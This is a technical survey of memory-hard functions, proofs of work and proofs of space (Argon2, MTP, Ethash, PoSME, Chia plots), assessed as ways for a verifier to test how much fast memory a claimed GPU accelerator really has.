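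The proof considers how much memory the responder holds when a challenge arrives. If it holds a lot, that step counts towards sustained space. If it holds less, then with constant probability it needs a long time to find the answer. Holding a moderate amount of memory throughout that time makes its cumulative memory large. If it lets its memory fall further, it has little stored for the next challenges and must recompute ancestors that take a lot of work. Under the random oracle assumption, any algorithm therefore either holds memory of order N for order N steps or has a cumulative memory of at least order N^2.49, compared with order N² for an honest run.

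The same method gives the first such bound for Argon2id, but it is much weaker. An algorithm must either hold on the order of N^0.75 blocks for on the order of N steps or have a cumulative complexity of about N^2.1. For an 80 GB instance, which has 78 million blocks, N^0.75 is about 830,000 blocks, or 0.85 GB. An algorithm that holds less has a cumulative complexity about 6 times that of the honest computation. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they show only the rough scale of the guarantee.

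Even with DEGSample, several tradeoffs remain open to a cheat. The theorem doesn't fix the constant in "order N", so the bound could be as low as a tenth of the memory. A responder can also compute a data-dependent function with any chosen fraction of the memory if it accepts a cumulative complexity of order N³, but no reasonable deadline would allow that at 78 million blocks. The unknown constant is therefore the bigger problem for a memory test, because a bound of order N doesn't distinguish 40 GB from 80 GB.

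### Checking a few blocks instead of all of them

Checking an Argon2 or scrypt result means running the whole function again. Biryukov and Khovratovich tried to avoid this with *Merkle Tree Proof* (MTP), an Argon2d-based proof of work for cryptocurrencies.

A Merkle tree hashes blocks in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash, the *root*, remains. Changing any block changes the root, so publishing the root commits the publisher to the blocks. To prove that a block belongs to the tree, the publisher sends an *opening*, which consists of the block and the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root. For two million blocks, a full opening has 21 such hashes.

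MTP works as follows:

1. The responder fills 2 GiB with Argon2d, using the challenge as the seed, and computes the Merkle root of all the blocks.
2. It picks a number called a nonce and hashes it with the challenge and the root. The result determines the position of a block. Hashing that block into the result gives the next position, and so on for 70 blocks.
3. If the final hash ends in enough zeros, the responder has a proof. Otherwise it tries another nonce.
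4. For each of the 70 positions, it sends the two parent blocks and the openings. The verifier computes the block from its parents and checks that all three belong to the root.

The proof is about 187 KiB, and the verifier does not need much memory. The 70 lookups for each nonce prevent a simpler attack. If the test for zeros used only the last Argon2 block, a cheat could fill the memory once and then try random values for that block, and a random sample would rarely expose the one false block.

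Sampling can still miss some false blocks. If a fraction ε of the blocks is false, all 70 samples miss them with probability (1 − ε)^70, which is 0.06% for ε = 10% but 49% for ε = 1%. A cheat can define false blocks by a short formula, so they work like stored blocks that take up no space, and they interrupt the chains of missing blocks. Biryukov and Khovratovich calculate that 70 samples limit a cheat's advantage in area times time to a factor of 4, if the search for a nonce takes about as long as filling the memory.

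The first version of MTP, from 2016, had worse problems. Dinur and Nadler found that the function that combines two blocks did not take the challenge as input. An attacker could reuse blocks from an earlier challenge, or prepare stretches of blocks whose second parents all came from a small range, store only that range, and reuse the stretches repeatedly. Bevand found that several lanes could share the same blocks, because the function did not take a block's position as input either. He also found that a cheat could submit the same opening 70 times, because the written rules did not require the verifier to check the positions. Biryukov and Khovratovich repaired the scheme in late 2017. The function now takes both the challenge and the position as input, the responder must also open the sampled block itself, and the verifier checks every position.

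Other designs make proofs easy to check but fill less memory. Equihash, the proof of work of the cryptocurrency Zcash, requires finding a set of bit strings that XOR to zero, which is hard to do without much memory. The version Zcash uses takes about 150 MB. Itsuku, a variant of MTP by Coelho and colleagues, uses 64-byte blocks and more reads per block. Biryukov and Khovratovich estimate that Itsuku could fill only 100 to 200 MiB in a second, while MTP fills 2 GiB in about 0.7 seconds.

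In a memory test, the verifier can wait for the root and then choose the positions itself, so the test doesn't need the nonce or the zeros, and a cheat gets only one attempt per challenge. The accelerator still has to hash all 80 GB into the tree, and on an ordinary processor that takes about as long as the Argon2 pass.

### What a timely answer shows about a GPU

With a single lane, Argon2d has the same flaw as scrypt on an H100. Each read must finish before the next can start, so one pass takes at least 28 seconds. With several thousand lanes, Argon2d can run enough reads at once to use the full memory bandwidth, and a single instance still covers the whole 80 GB.

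When Argon2 makes a single pass, using many lanes gives a cheat a new way to save memory. Biryukov and colleagues point out that lanes don't read each other's final segments, so a cheat can compute those segments one after another and keep only the last block of each. On a processor with one core per lane, doing so would leave most cores idle. A GPU with more lanes than it needs could process the final segments in groups and lose little time, cutting the memory from 80 GB to little more than 60 GB. A second pass prevents this because it needs the old blocks.

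In two passes, the H100 moves at least 400 GB. The first pass reads and writes 80 GB each, and the second also reads the old blocks. At 3.35 TB/s this takes 0.12 seconds. Other hardware would need at least the following times, if arithmetic were free except on the server processor:

| Hardware | Least time for two passes over 80 GB |
|---|---|
| H100, data in HBM | 0.12 s |
| One card with 128 GB of GDDR7 at 2 TB/s | 0.20 s |
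| Two 40 GB cards linked by PCIe 5.0 | 0.55 s |
| 100 server cores at 2.5 GB/s each | 0.64 s |
| H100, data in host memory over PCIe 5.0 | 3.75 s |

The two-card figure shows an advantage of Argon2 over scrypt. A responder can spread separate scrypt instances over several cards without slowing them down, but Argon2's lanes read from each other, so about half of the second parents have to cross the link. A faster link such as NVLink at 450 GB/s removes this obstacle, because it carries the same traffic in less than 0.08 seconds. The server figure assumes that every core is as fast as the laptop core on which Biryukov and colleagues measured Argon2d in 2015, and that memory bandwidth doesn't slow the cores down.

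A deadline of 0.15 seconds would exclude everything in the table except HBM. A card as fast as the H100 would also miss the deadline if it had to recompute half of the blocks, since that takes at least 1.5 times as long even for one pass. A card with a third of the memory would need four times the H100's speed. Judging by the best published attacks, finishing within the deadline is good evidence of well over 40 GB in fast memory, but the theorem for Argon2id guarantees only about 1 GB. The published penalties may also be different for thousands of lanes, since the designers had two to eight in mind.

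An honest H100 may or may not be able to meet that deadline. Based on the operations in the specification, G takes roughly 6,000 simple 32-bit operations per block, so two passes in 0.12 seconds would require about 8 trillion operations per second. That is less than half of what scrypt would need to use the full bandwidth, but it is still a heavy load. If it slows the H100 to 0.2 seconds, the verifier can no longer distinguish the H100 from the card with GDDR7.

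Preparing the answers in advance takes less time than with scrypt. The laptop in the designers' tests filled memory at 5.4 GB/s with four threads. At that speed, a machine with enough DRAM would need about 30 seconds per challenge, or three and a half days to prepare one challenge for each of 10,000 accelerators.

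## Ethash and functions limited by memory bandwidth

In the early 2000s, several researchers wanted to deter spam by making the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each email. This would delay an ordinary user by a few seconds but take too much computing time for someone sending millions of messages. Puzzles that tested processor speed were unfair because a new desktop computer was many times faster than an old laptop or a handheld organiser. In *Moderately Hard, Memory-bound Functions*, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues (2003) instead proposed puzzles limited by memory latency, the time a processor waits for data from memory, which usually differed by no more than a factor of two among machines of the previous five years. They decided against memory bandwidth because it varied more between machines, but a verifier looking for accelerators needs that variation.

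*On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* (Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, 2003) describes a puzzle called MBound that uses a 16 MB table of random numbers, twice the size of the largest processor caches the paper considers. The sender of an email walks 2,048 steps through the table, and the number read at each step helps determine the next position. If a hash of the final state ends in enough zeros, the sender attaches the walk's number to the email. Otherwise, the sender starts a new walk. The receiver repeats only the successful walk.

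In "On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam", Dwork, Goldberg and Naor proposed MBound, a puzzle that an email sender must solve for each message. Their model ignores computation and counts only cache misses, which are reads that go to main memory. They proved, under the random oracle assumption, that a sender cannot avoid most of these misses. In their tests, a television set-top box took 43 times as long as the fastest computer on a processor-bound puzzle, but only 4.6 times as long on MBound.

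One drawback was that everyone had to download the table, since random numbers can't be compressed. Dwork, Naor and Wee, in *Pebbling and Proofs of Work*, showed how to generate the table from a short description. They warned that a cheat might use that description to compute entries in cache and rarely read from memory, so they derived the table from a graph that is hard to pebble with little space. Ethash also generates its table from a short description, but its designers deliberately made single entries easy to compute.

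### How Ethash works

Ethash was the mining puzzle of the cryptocurrency Ethereum until the network stopped mining on 15 September 2022. The designers of its predecessor, *Dagger-Hashimoto*, wanted custom chips to bring as little advantage as possible and wanted devices with little memory to be able to check a block. The Ethereum Foundation's *ethereum.ethash*, a specification in the form of a program, gives these steps:

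1. A public seed determines a small table, 16 MiB in size when Ethereum started. The specification calls it the cache, although it has nothing to do with a processor's cache.
2. The small table determines a large dataset, which started at 1 GiB. Each 64-byte entry takes 256 reads from the small table, and each read's position depends on the result so far.
3. The miner hashes the new block's header together with a nonce to get a 128-byte state. The state then selects a 128-byte piece of the dataset, and the miner mixes that piece into the state. This happens 64 times.
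4. The miner hashes the final state. If the result starts with enough zeros, the miner wins the block. Otherwise it tries another nonce.

A verifier needs only the small table to check a winning nonce. It rebuilds the 64 pieces the nonce uses, which takes 64 × 2 × 256 = 32,768 reads from that table. A miner tries millions of nonces per second, so it is much better off keeping the whole dataset in memory.

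For any one nonce, each read has to wait for the previous one, as in scrypt. But different nonces are independent, so a GPU can work on thousands of them at once and keep its memory busy. All these attempts can share one dataset that fills the memory, whereas scrypt instances would have to divide it among themselves.

### From bandwidth to hash rate

Each attempt reads 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KiB, from the dataset. This limits the speed:

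hashes per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes.

The table compares this ceiling with the measured rates of three graphics cards, in millions of hashes per second (MH/s). The rate for the GTX 1070 comes from Legit Reviews' *GeForce GTX 1070 Ethereum Mining*, and the other two come from Tom's Hardware's *How to Optimize Your GPU for Ethereum Mining (Updated)*. The testers did not tune the cards for these measurements.

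| GPU | Specified bandwidth | Ceiling | Measured | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1070 | 256 GB/s | 31 MH/s | 27 MH/s | 86% |
| RTX 3080 | 760 GB/s | 93 MH/s | 85 MH/s | 92% |
| RTX 3090 | 936 GB/s | 114 MH/s | 105 MH/s | 92% |
| H100 | 3,350 GB/s | 409 MH/s | – | – |

Other tests confirm that memory limits the hash rate. The GTX 1070 Ti has more processor cores than the GTX 1070, but Legit Reviews' *NVIDIA GeForce GTX 1070 Ti Ethereum Mining Performance* found no significant gain from them. Tom's Hardware's *Which GPU Is Best for Mining Ethereum?* reports that hash rates generally rose with memory frequency. AMD's Radeon R9 390 was an exception because its processor was the bottleneck. The formula therefore gives only an upper limit, and a verifier would have to measure how close an honest prover's H100 comes to 409 MH/s before setting a deadline.

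A card can also exceed its specified bandwidth if its memory is overclocked. Legit Reviews got 33 MH/s from a GTX 1070 with overclocked memory, which corresponds to 270 GB/s, about 6% above the specification.

Ethereum miners ran this test on a very large scale. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) reports that they were computing 874 trillion hashes per second a week before mining ended. Each hash reads 8 KiB, so the miners were reading about 7 million terabytes per second, which would take at least 2.1 million H100s to match.

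### How the dataset shut out small cards

Ethash also tests capacity, because its dataset grows by 8 MiB every 30,000 blocks. *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) gives the usual time between blocks as about 13 seconds, so the dataset grows by roughly 0.6 GiB a year. TechPowerUp warned that this would become a problem for cards such as the 3 GB version of the GTX 1060 and the 4 GB versions of the RX 480 and RX 580. The dataset reached 4 GiB at block 11,520,000, about five years after Ethereum's launch in 2015. A reader commenting on TechSpot's *Ethereum Mining Benchmark* wrote that a card becomes nearly useless once the dataset outgrows its memory.

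Ethash mining is the closest large-scale precedent for testing both the size and the speed of GPU memory. However, a card's hash rate showed only that it could hold the current dataset, which had grown to about 5 GiB by the end of Ethereum mining, and not how much more memory it had. For example, NVIDIA sold two mining cards with 10 GB each but advertised 45 MH/s for one and 86 MH/s for the other.

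To test an H100, a verifier would need a dataset close to 80 GB. The small table is about 1/64 the size of the dataset, so it would be 1.25 GB. To build the dataset, the H100 would have to read about 20 TB from the small table, which would take at least six seconds. According to the documentation of *C/C++ implementation of Ethash*, building the small table takes about half a second at its early size of 16 MiB. If the time grows in proportion to size, the verifier would need about 40 seconds to build a 1.25 GB table. The verifier could then use that table to check answers from any number of accelerators, whereas scrypt and Argon2 require a full computation for each expected answer.

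If part of the dataset doesn't fit in HBM, the responder can fetch that part from host memory or recompute it from the small table. The next table gives upper limits for an H100 in both cases, assuming that the small table is in HBM and arithmetic takes no time. Recomputing a 128-byte piece requires 32 KiB of reads, 256 times as much as fetching the finished piece.

| Share of the dataset missing from HBM | Fetched over PCIe 5.0 | Recomputed |
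|---|---|---|
| 0 | 409 MH/s | 409 MH/s |
| 1% | about 410 MH/s | 115 MH/s |
| 10% | 78 MH/s | 15 MH/s |
| 50% | 16 MH/s | 3.2 MH/s |
| 100% | 8 MH/s | 1.6 MH/s |

The H100 could keep about 1.9% of the data, or 1.5 GB, in host memory without slowing down, but beyond that its speed drops quickly. A scrypt responder can discard half its blocks by doing 25% more hashing, but an Ethash responder that is missing half the dataset runs at least 26 times slower.

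### Ways to pass without the claimed accelerator

Recomputation becomes much more attractive if the small table fits into on-chip SRAM. An Ethash attempt with none of the dataset stored reads 2 MiB from the small table. At 150 TB/s, a single Groq 3 chip could deliver enough data for about 72 MH/s, more than twice the rate of an overclocked GTX 1070. For an 80 GB dataset, six chips would have enough bandwidth to match the H100's 409 MH/s and enough room for the small table, whereas storing the full dataset would take 160 chips. Six is a lower limit, because the chips would also have to exchange data and perform more than 200 trillion multiplications per second. The verifier could require more than 256 reads per entry, but this would increase the work of its own checks and the honest responder's set-up time by the same factor.

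Manufacturers also built custom chips for Ethash. Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining hardware, released one in 2018, according to *Ethereum ECCPoW* (2021). Kiffer and colleagues say that such chips never became prominent. *Blockchain Consensus Algorithms* (2020) gives a likely reason: memory access remains the bottleneck even if a chip has special circuits for the mixing, so the chip needs as much memory as a general-purpose computer to match its speed. That suited Ethereum, but the problem for a verifier is that a chip with fast memory and a simple mixing circuit can pass the test even if it cannot run a neural network.

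ProgPoW, a proposed replacement for Ethash that Ethereum never adopted, would have addressed this by adding random sequences of arithmetic to the main loop, as *Is Ethereum’s ProgPoW ASIC Resistant?* describes. A chip would then have needed general arithmetic units similar to a GPU's.

Hash rates also add up across devices. *Cryptocurrency Egalitarianism* (2019) lists a mining rig with twelve AMD RX 570 gaming cards that reaches 360 MH/s, 88% of the H100's ceiling. Each of these cards could hold its own copy of Ethereum's dataset. With an 80 GB dataset, they would have to share one copy and fetch most pieces from each other, so the speed of the links between them would affect their hash rate.

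A single Rubin GPU has enough memory for three separate 80 GB datasets, but it could answer in place of five H100s if they all used the same dataset. The verifier could prevent this by giving each claimed H100 its own seed, but would then have to build a separate small table for each one.

### Taking luck out of the timing

Ethereum's miners found solutions by chance, so the time taken to find one is a poor basis for a deadline. Rosenthal's *On The Cost Distribution of a Memory Bound Function* describes the same problem in MBound. A sender has almost a 12% chance of finding a solution with at most an eighth of the average effort, and some senders need several times the average. A verifier can therefore infer little from one successful answer about how much work the responder did.

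Rosenthal suggested making the success condition easier and asking for every success within a fixed range. With Ethash, the verifier could send a fresh header and a range of 4.09 billion nonces, enough to occupy an H100 for ten seconds at its maximum hash rate, and ask for every nonce whose hash starts with 20 zero bits. An honest responder would find about 3,900, with a standard deviation of about 62. One that tried only 90% of the range would find about 3,510, more than six standard deviations fewer.

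The verifier has to confirm that the listed nonces are real. At 100 nanoseconds per read, 32,768 reads take about 3 milliseconds, so checking the full list would take one ordinary processor core about 13 seconds. The verifier could also check only a random sample.

### Bandwidth-hard functions and energy

In 2017, Ren and Devadas introduced *bandwidth-hard functions*. Their starting point was that custom chips save electricity as well as space. A custom chip may need far less energy than an ordinary processor to compute a hash, but both use about the same energy to move data to and from external memory. *Bandwidth-Hard Functions from Random Permutations* (Bhattacharyya and Mandal, 2022) explains that a function is bandwidth-hard if memory access accounts for most of the energy used to compute it.

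The proofs use a pebble game with two colours. A red pebble means that a label is in the chip's cache, and a blue pebble means that it is in external memory. The number of red pebbles is limited, while blue ones are unlimited. The player can compute a new label only if all its parents have red pebbles. Turning a red pebble blue means writing the label to memory, and turning a blue pebble red means reading it back. The total cost is

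energy = *c*ᵣ × hashes + *c*ᵦ × data moved,

where *c*ᵣ is the energy for one hash and *c*ᵦ is the energy for moving one unit of data.

In the eight-node graph from the earlier pebbling example, a player with two red pebbles and no external memory needs 11 hashes because it has to recompute labels 1 and 2. With external memory, it needs eight hashes, plus four transfers to write both labels out and read them back later. If the chip hashes very efficiently, the three extra hashes may use less energy than the four transfers, in which case the memory goes unused. A bandwidth-hard function needs a graph in which recomputation takes so much energy that even the most efficient chip has to move a lot of data.

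This guarantee concerns energy and does not limit elapsed time. In the model, moving 80 GB uses the same energy whether it takes 24 milliseconds from HBM or 1.25 seconds over PCIe. According to Bhattacharyya and Mandal, later work proved that scrypt and Argon2i are bandwidth-hard for suitable cache sizes. Yet a single scrypt instance uses less than 0.1% of an H100's memory bandwidth. To use the guarantee directly, the verifier would need a trustworthy reading of the responder's power consumption and would have to know that the responder has no chip with a larger cache than the proof assumes.

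### Equihash and Cuckoo Cycle

Some memory-intensive puzzles are much quicker to check than Ethash. One is Equihash, by Biryukov and Khovratovich. In the version Zcash uses, the solver generates about two million hashes and repeatedly sorts them to find a set that XORs to zero. The checker computes and combines only the 512 hashes in the solution. Cuckoo Cycle, by John Tromp, uses a hash function to define a random graph with hundreds of millions of edges. The solver looks for a loop of 42 edges, and the checker recomputes those edges and confirms that they form a loop.

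However, a correct solution does not show which method the solver used, and different methods need different amounts of memory. A Cuckoo Cycle solver can use only about one bit per edge while it removes dead ends. For 2²⁹ edges that is 64 MiB, only slightly more than an H100's L2 cache. Faster solvers use much more memory. The number of solutions also varies between puzzles, so a timed test would need many puzzles, and a responder could distribute these over many small devices.

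### A latency test that favours ordinary processors

*PoSME* (Condrey, April 2026) returns to latency, which Abadi and colleagues chose in 2003 because it differs so little between machines. It proposes a "proof of sequential memory execution", in which the responder fills an arena of memory, normally 1 GiB, and then performs tens of millions of steps. In each step it makes eight reads, each at an address that depends on the previous read, and then overwrites one block. Because the contents keep changing, a responder that discards a block has to replay the block's history to recover it. As in MTP, the verifier checks a random sample of steps using Merkle trees.

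Condrey ran the procedure on four data-centre GPUs and found them 14 to 19 times slower than the CPUs in the same cloud servers. On the H100, a step took 82.3 microseconds, compared with 5.9 on the CPU in the same server. The paper's abstract describes the baseline as a consumer CPU, but these measurements used the server CPUs.

Memory latency explains only a small part of this gap. Nine accesses at the 353 nanoseconds that Manjunath and Ramachandra M measured take 3.2 microseconds, or 4% of the H100's time per step. The arena in this comparison was only 64 MiB, so most of it would have fitted into the H100's L2 cache. Much of the remaining time probably went into hashing, which is slow on a single GPU thread. If latency were the only factor, the CPU would still be faster, but the ratio would be closer to 3.5 to 1.

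Running many instances in parallel does not change this much. An H100 can hold at most 80 arenas of 1 GiB. Condrey calculates that they would use less than 9% of its bandwidth, assuming a random read from HBM takes 20 nanoseconds. If a read takes 353 nanoseconds, they would use about 0.4%. A verifier who ranked machines by their speed on one PoSME instance would therefore place an ordinary server, and probably a good laptop, above an H100.

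In *Proof of Sequential Memory Execution (PoSME)*, an experimental Internet-Draft from May 2026, Condrey (2026) calls the design a "hardware-discriminator", meant to separate ordinary computers from special hardware. Condrey concedes that a chip with very large SRAM would have a significant advantage. The responder records how long each step takes, and the verifier tries to detect such chips by checking whether the times show the small irregularities typical of DRAM. But a responder that controls its own machine can add random delays to those records.

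## Chia's proof of space

A *proof of space* lets a machine show that it is storing data while doing almost no computation, whereas an Ethash miner had to keep its GPU busy all day. Dziembowski, Faust, Kolmogorov and Pietrzak proposed the idea in 2013, and later projects used it to design cryptocurrencies that need far less electricity than Bitcoin. The best known is Chia, which Bram Cohen and Ryan Singer founded in 2017. It runs mostly on hard disks.

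*On the (in)security of Proofs-of-Space based Longest-Chain Blockchains* (Baig and Pietrzak, 2025) describes a proof of space as a two-phase protocol. In the set-up phase, the responder fills N bits of storage with a file called a *plot*. This takes at least N steps, because the responder has to write every bit, and it should not take much longer. In the second phase, the verifier sends random challenges, and the responder answers each one by reading a tiny part of the plot.

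Baig and Pietrzak explain that, for a blockchain, it is enough if a responder that stores a fraction α of the plot fails a fraction 1 − α of the challenges. A responder that stores 60% would then have a 0.004% chance of passing 20 challenges in a row. Small reductions in storage are harder to detect, since a responder that stores 95% would still have a 0.6% chance of passing 100 in a row.

No construction can stop a responder from cheating by deleting the plot, waiting for a challenge and running the whole set-up again before answering. The deadline therefore has to be shorter than the fastest possible set-up, and GPUs have made set-ups very fast.

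### Two kinds of plot

In the version by Dziembowski and co-authors, the plot consists of the labels of a graph that is hard to pebble with few pebbles. As in MTP, the responder sends the Merkle root of all the labels, and the verifier checks a random sample of labels against their parents. In later challenges, the verifier asks for random labels with their openings. For 80 GB of labels, an opening is about 32 hashes, or 1 KB.

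Requiring every prover to publish a root before taking part suits a verifier with a list of known accelerators, but it is awkward for a cryptocurrency that anyone can join. Chia therefore uses a kind of plot that needs no root.

Suppose *f* is a hash-like function that maps each number from 1 to N to a number in that range. The responder computes *f* for every number and stores the results in a sorted table. The verifier sends a number *y*, and the responder has to find an *x* with *f*(*x*) = *y*. This takes one lookup with the table, but without it the responder would seem to have to try one number after another.

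In 1980, the cryptographer Martin Hellman found a much better method. In a small example, *f* moves through the numbers 1 to 12 in this order:

1 → 8 → 3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9 → 5 → 12 → 4 → 10 → 7 → 1

A cheat stores only every third number, which gives 1, 11, 9 and 4. The verifier asks which number *f* maps to 2. The cheat computes *f*(2) = 9, finds 9 in its list, goes back to the previous stored number, 11, and works forward. *f*(11) is 6 and *f*(6) is 2, so the answer is 6. The cheat has stored only a third of the table and evaluated *f* three times.

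With 2³² numbers, about 4.3 billion, the full table takes 17 GB. A cheat that keeps every 65,536th number stores only half a megabyte and evaluates *f* 65,536 times per answer, which takes about 3 milliseconds at 50 nanoseconds per evaluation. The attack works less well if *f* sometimes sends two numbers to the same result, as ordinary hash functions do, because different chains can then merge. Even so, Hellman's method needs only about N^(2/3) stored entries and as many evaluations, which is 2.6 million of each. The evaluations take 0.13 seconds per answer.

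Abusalah and co-authors, including Cohen and Pietrzak, blocked this attack in 2017 with a function whose inputs must match. Two numbers *x* and *x*′ match if flipping every bit of *f*(*x*) gives *f*(*x*′). A second hash function then combines the two numbers into the output. To take one step along a chain, a cheat would have to find the partner of *x*, which means inverting *f*, the same kind of problem the cheat was trying to solve. An honest responder avoids this by computing *f* for all the numbers, sorting the results and finding all the matching pairs at once.

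Repeating the matching on the pairs makes the function harder still to invert. Under the random oracle assumption, Abusalah and co-authors proved that, for any fixed *k*, they can build a function for which a responder with storage S needs at least on the order of

(N/S)^*k* steps per answer.

The table applies this to different amounts of storage, ignoring constants. The column for *k* = 1 also describes Hellman's attack on the 12-number example.

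| Share of the plot kept | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 steps | 4 steps | 16 steps |
| 1/10 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

The bound is strong against a responder that stores a thousandth of the plot and very weak against one that stores half.

### Seven tables and a few reads

Chia's users, called farmers, fill disks with plots and earn coins when one of their plots contains a good enough answer to a challenge. In the original format, a standard plot starts from 2³² numbers. The first table contains a hash of each number. The second contains pairs of matching entries from the first, the third contains pairs of matching entries from the second, and so on up to the seventh. Each entry in the last table therefore depends on 64 starting numbers. The finished plot is 101.4 GiB (109 GB).

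The network issues a new challenge every ten minutes and gives farmers 64 chances to answer it, about nine seconds apart. A *plot filter* lets only one plot in 256 take part each time, so any one plot has to answer about 36 times a day. The farmer's computer looks up the entries in the last table that fit the challenge and follows one line of pointers down through the tables. This takes about seven reads and shows how good the answer is. The computer follows the other pointers only if the answer could win, and then sends the 64 starting numbers, 256 bytes in total. Anyone can check them by repeating the hashes and the matching.

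A plot has one answer per challenge on average, but none for more than a third of challenges, so a verifier has to count answers over many challenges, as with Ethash. In 1,000 challenges, a responder that had deleted a tenth of the last table would find about 900 answers instead of the expected 1,000, a shortfall of about three standard deviations.

### Smaller plots and faster plotting

Farmers soon found ways to store less. According to Chia Network's *Community Call · April 16, 2026* (2026), two developers known as Mad Max and Dr. Plotter reduced the size of plots by about 50%. Their plots contain other data structures, from which a computer can quickly rebuild the missing parts of a proof. This requires extra computation at every challenge, which farmers with large collections of plots often run on a GPU.

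*Green by Design?* (Djerrab, Gritti and Benzenati, 2026) lists two milder levels of compression, with plots of 81 and 78 GiB. The authors measured the energy used to answer challenges and noticed no difference between compressed and ordinary plots, but they had only 20 plots. With a filter of 256, one of the 20 has to answer about every two minutes, so the extra work would barely show.

More frequent challenges make compression less attractive. In June 2024, Chia changed its filter so that twice as many plots take part in each challenge. SpaceFarmers' *Chia Forks* warned that this would double the load for compressed plots, and advised farmers who could not keep up to add processors or GPUs, remove plots, or make new ones with less compression. A verifier could also discourage compression by issuing challenges more often, since an honest responder needs only a few reads to answer each one.

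The set-up also became much faster. Djerrab and colleagues timed several programs on a server with 512 GiB of DRAM and eight V100s, NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from 2017:

| Program | Time per plot | Energy per plot |
|---|---|---|
| Chia's standard plotter | 379 minutes | 5.0 kWh |
| MadMax, on the CPU | 64 minutes | 0.93 kWh |
| BladeBit, in DRAM | 11 minutes | 0.17 kWh |
| BladeBit, with a GPU | 7.3 minutes | 0.09 kWh |

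BladeBit compressed its plots to 81 GiB, so the comparison slightly favours it. Most of the gain comes from keeping intermediate results in memory. The standard plotter wrote 1.64 TiB per plot to the server's flash drive, while BladeBit wrote less than 0.1 TiB.

*VaultxGPU* (Fatunmbi, Gandhi and Logan, 2026) reports even shorter times for a simpler plot with two tables. In its record run, in June 2026, the program filled a plot of 2³¹ starting numbers in 45.4 seconds. A single processor thread took 2,688 seconds, and the best run with 384 threads took 52.2 seconds. A Chia plot has five more tables, so these times are a poor guide to how fast a GPU could make one. The paper also states that the first table alone needs 24.7 GB of GPU memory at this size, but the GPUs it lists for that version of the program have 16 GB, and it does not explain the discrepancy.

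They also tested a version for NVIDIA GPUs, which took 53.8 seconds on hardware that included 32 GB cards. Writing the plot to disk took 59% of that time. A responder that left the plot in GPU memory could skip this step and finish in about 22 seconds.

### The new format

Chia Network, the company behind the cryptocurrency, has designed a new plot format to resist compression and fast plotting. Its *Changes Coming to 3.0* (2026) describes plots of about 1 GiB instead of 100 GiB. Each plot starts from 2²⁸ numbers and keeps only one table. Farmers can group thousands of these plots to answer together, with two reads for the whole group.

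To answer a challenge, the farmer's computer has to link pieces of the stored table into a chain of 16. Chia Network says this takes about 60,000 hashes with a complete plot. If the farmer has dropped one bit from each entry to save space, false matches appear at every link and raise the number of hashes to about 536 million. Dropping two bits raises it to more than 23 trillion. The company estimates that the best attack with an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card, would drop an average of 0.73 bits per entry and save about 2.5% of the space. At that rate, dropping two bits would save about 7%. If the designers' own estimates are right, the new format closes most of the gap that the 2017 theorem left open.

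The new format also has an adjustable *strength*. Each step up roughly doubles the work of making a plot without changing its size, so Chia can respond to faster GPUs by raising the minimum strength.

The network had not switched to the new format by early December 2026. In March, Chia Network's *FAQ* gave November 2026 as the expected date, although the company's *Introduction* to the format said it did not expect to finalise the format until 2027. Its *Timeline*, updated on 2 December 2026, gives no release date for the required software and says the block at which the change takes effect is still undecided. After the switch, the old plots' chance of winning will fall to zero over about 256 days.

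### Refilling the same space

Suppose a responder has room for one plot but claims to have ten. Each plot has its own identifier, which is an input to its hashes. When a challenge arrives, the responder can try *replotting*: it fills its space under the first identifier, finds the answer, then refills the same space under the second, and so on for all ten. This only works if it can complete ten full set-ups before the deadline.

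Chia's filter makes a related trick more profitable. A cheat can wait for the challenge, choose an identifier that passes the filter, make only that plot, and delete it after answering. With a filter of 256, this one plot earns as much for that challenge as 256 plots on disk. Chia Network says this becomes a danger once someone can make a plot in less than about 30 seconds.

In the new format, an RTX 5090 needs about two seconds per plot. But each plot is only a hundredth of the old size, and the new rules prevent a plot from passing the filter several times in a row. The Chia Network FAQ estimates that one such card could imitate about 20 TB of storage. It prices the card at $3,700 and the storage at $20, and concludes that imitating storage costs nearly 200 times as much as honest farming. The $20 figure must be a mistake, since 20 TB of disk space costs hundreds of dollars. The real ratio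 is probably closer to ten, before counting the card's electricity.

Replotting is also a danger to blockchains, even though new blocks arrive too often for an attacker to refill the space for each one as it arrives. Baig and Pietrzak proved that the attacker can get around this limit by secretly writing an alternative history of the chain. In their model, honest users always have φ times as much space as the attacker, their space can change by at most a factor of 1 + ε per block, and replotting takes as long as ρ blocks.

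The attacker waits until it has as much space as the honest users had at some quieter time. Because answers cost almost nothing once a plot exists, it can then produce a long stretch of quiet history all at once. It spends the time it has saved on replotting, in order to fake a shorter stretch in which much more space was in use. Whatever rule the network uses to choose between two histories, an attacker can get a false one accepted if it rewrites

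φ² · ρ / ε blocks.

If honest users have twice the attacker's space, the space changes by at most 1% per block, and replotting takes four blocks, the attacker would rewrite 1,600 blocks, or 11 days of history at one block every ten minutes. Baig and Pietrzak also found a rule that forces the attacker to rewrite at least φ · ρ / ε blocks, which is 800 in this example, so no attack can do much better than theirs.

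Chia avoids this result by adding a *verifiable delay function*, a calculation that takes many steps in sequence but is quick to check. Using more processors does not speed it up, so an attacker cannot produce a long history all at once. In *Nakamoto Consensus from Multiple Resources*, Baig, Günther and Pietrzak (2025) analysed Chia's rule, which multiplies the space behind a block by the speed of this calculation. They proved that the rule protects against secretly written histories as long as honest users have the larger product. The theorem excludes replotting, which they say a careful design can prevent in practice by limiting how much a single block counts.

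A verifier that tests accelerators doesn't need a delay function, because it has its own clock and chooses each challenge itself, so nobody can answer in advance. It only has to consider how quickly a responder can refill its memory.

### Proofs of space without a random oracle

The security proofs for both kinds of plot use the random oracle assumption, which is false for real hash functions. *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (Ball and Guan, August 2026) shows how to do without this assumption.

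The verifier must be able to describe the plot in a short message, but the responder must be unable to compress it. These requirements seem to conflict, and Ball and Guan meet both by using two time limits. Their function takes a long time to expand a short random seed into a long string. Within a shorter time limit, nobody can produce that string from anything much shorter than the string itself, even with the seed.

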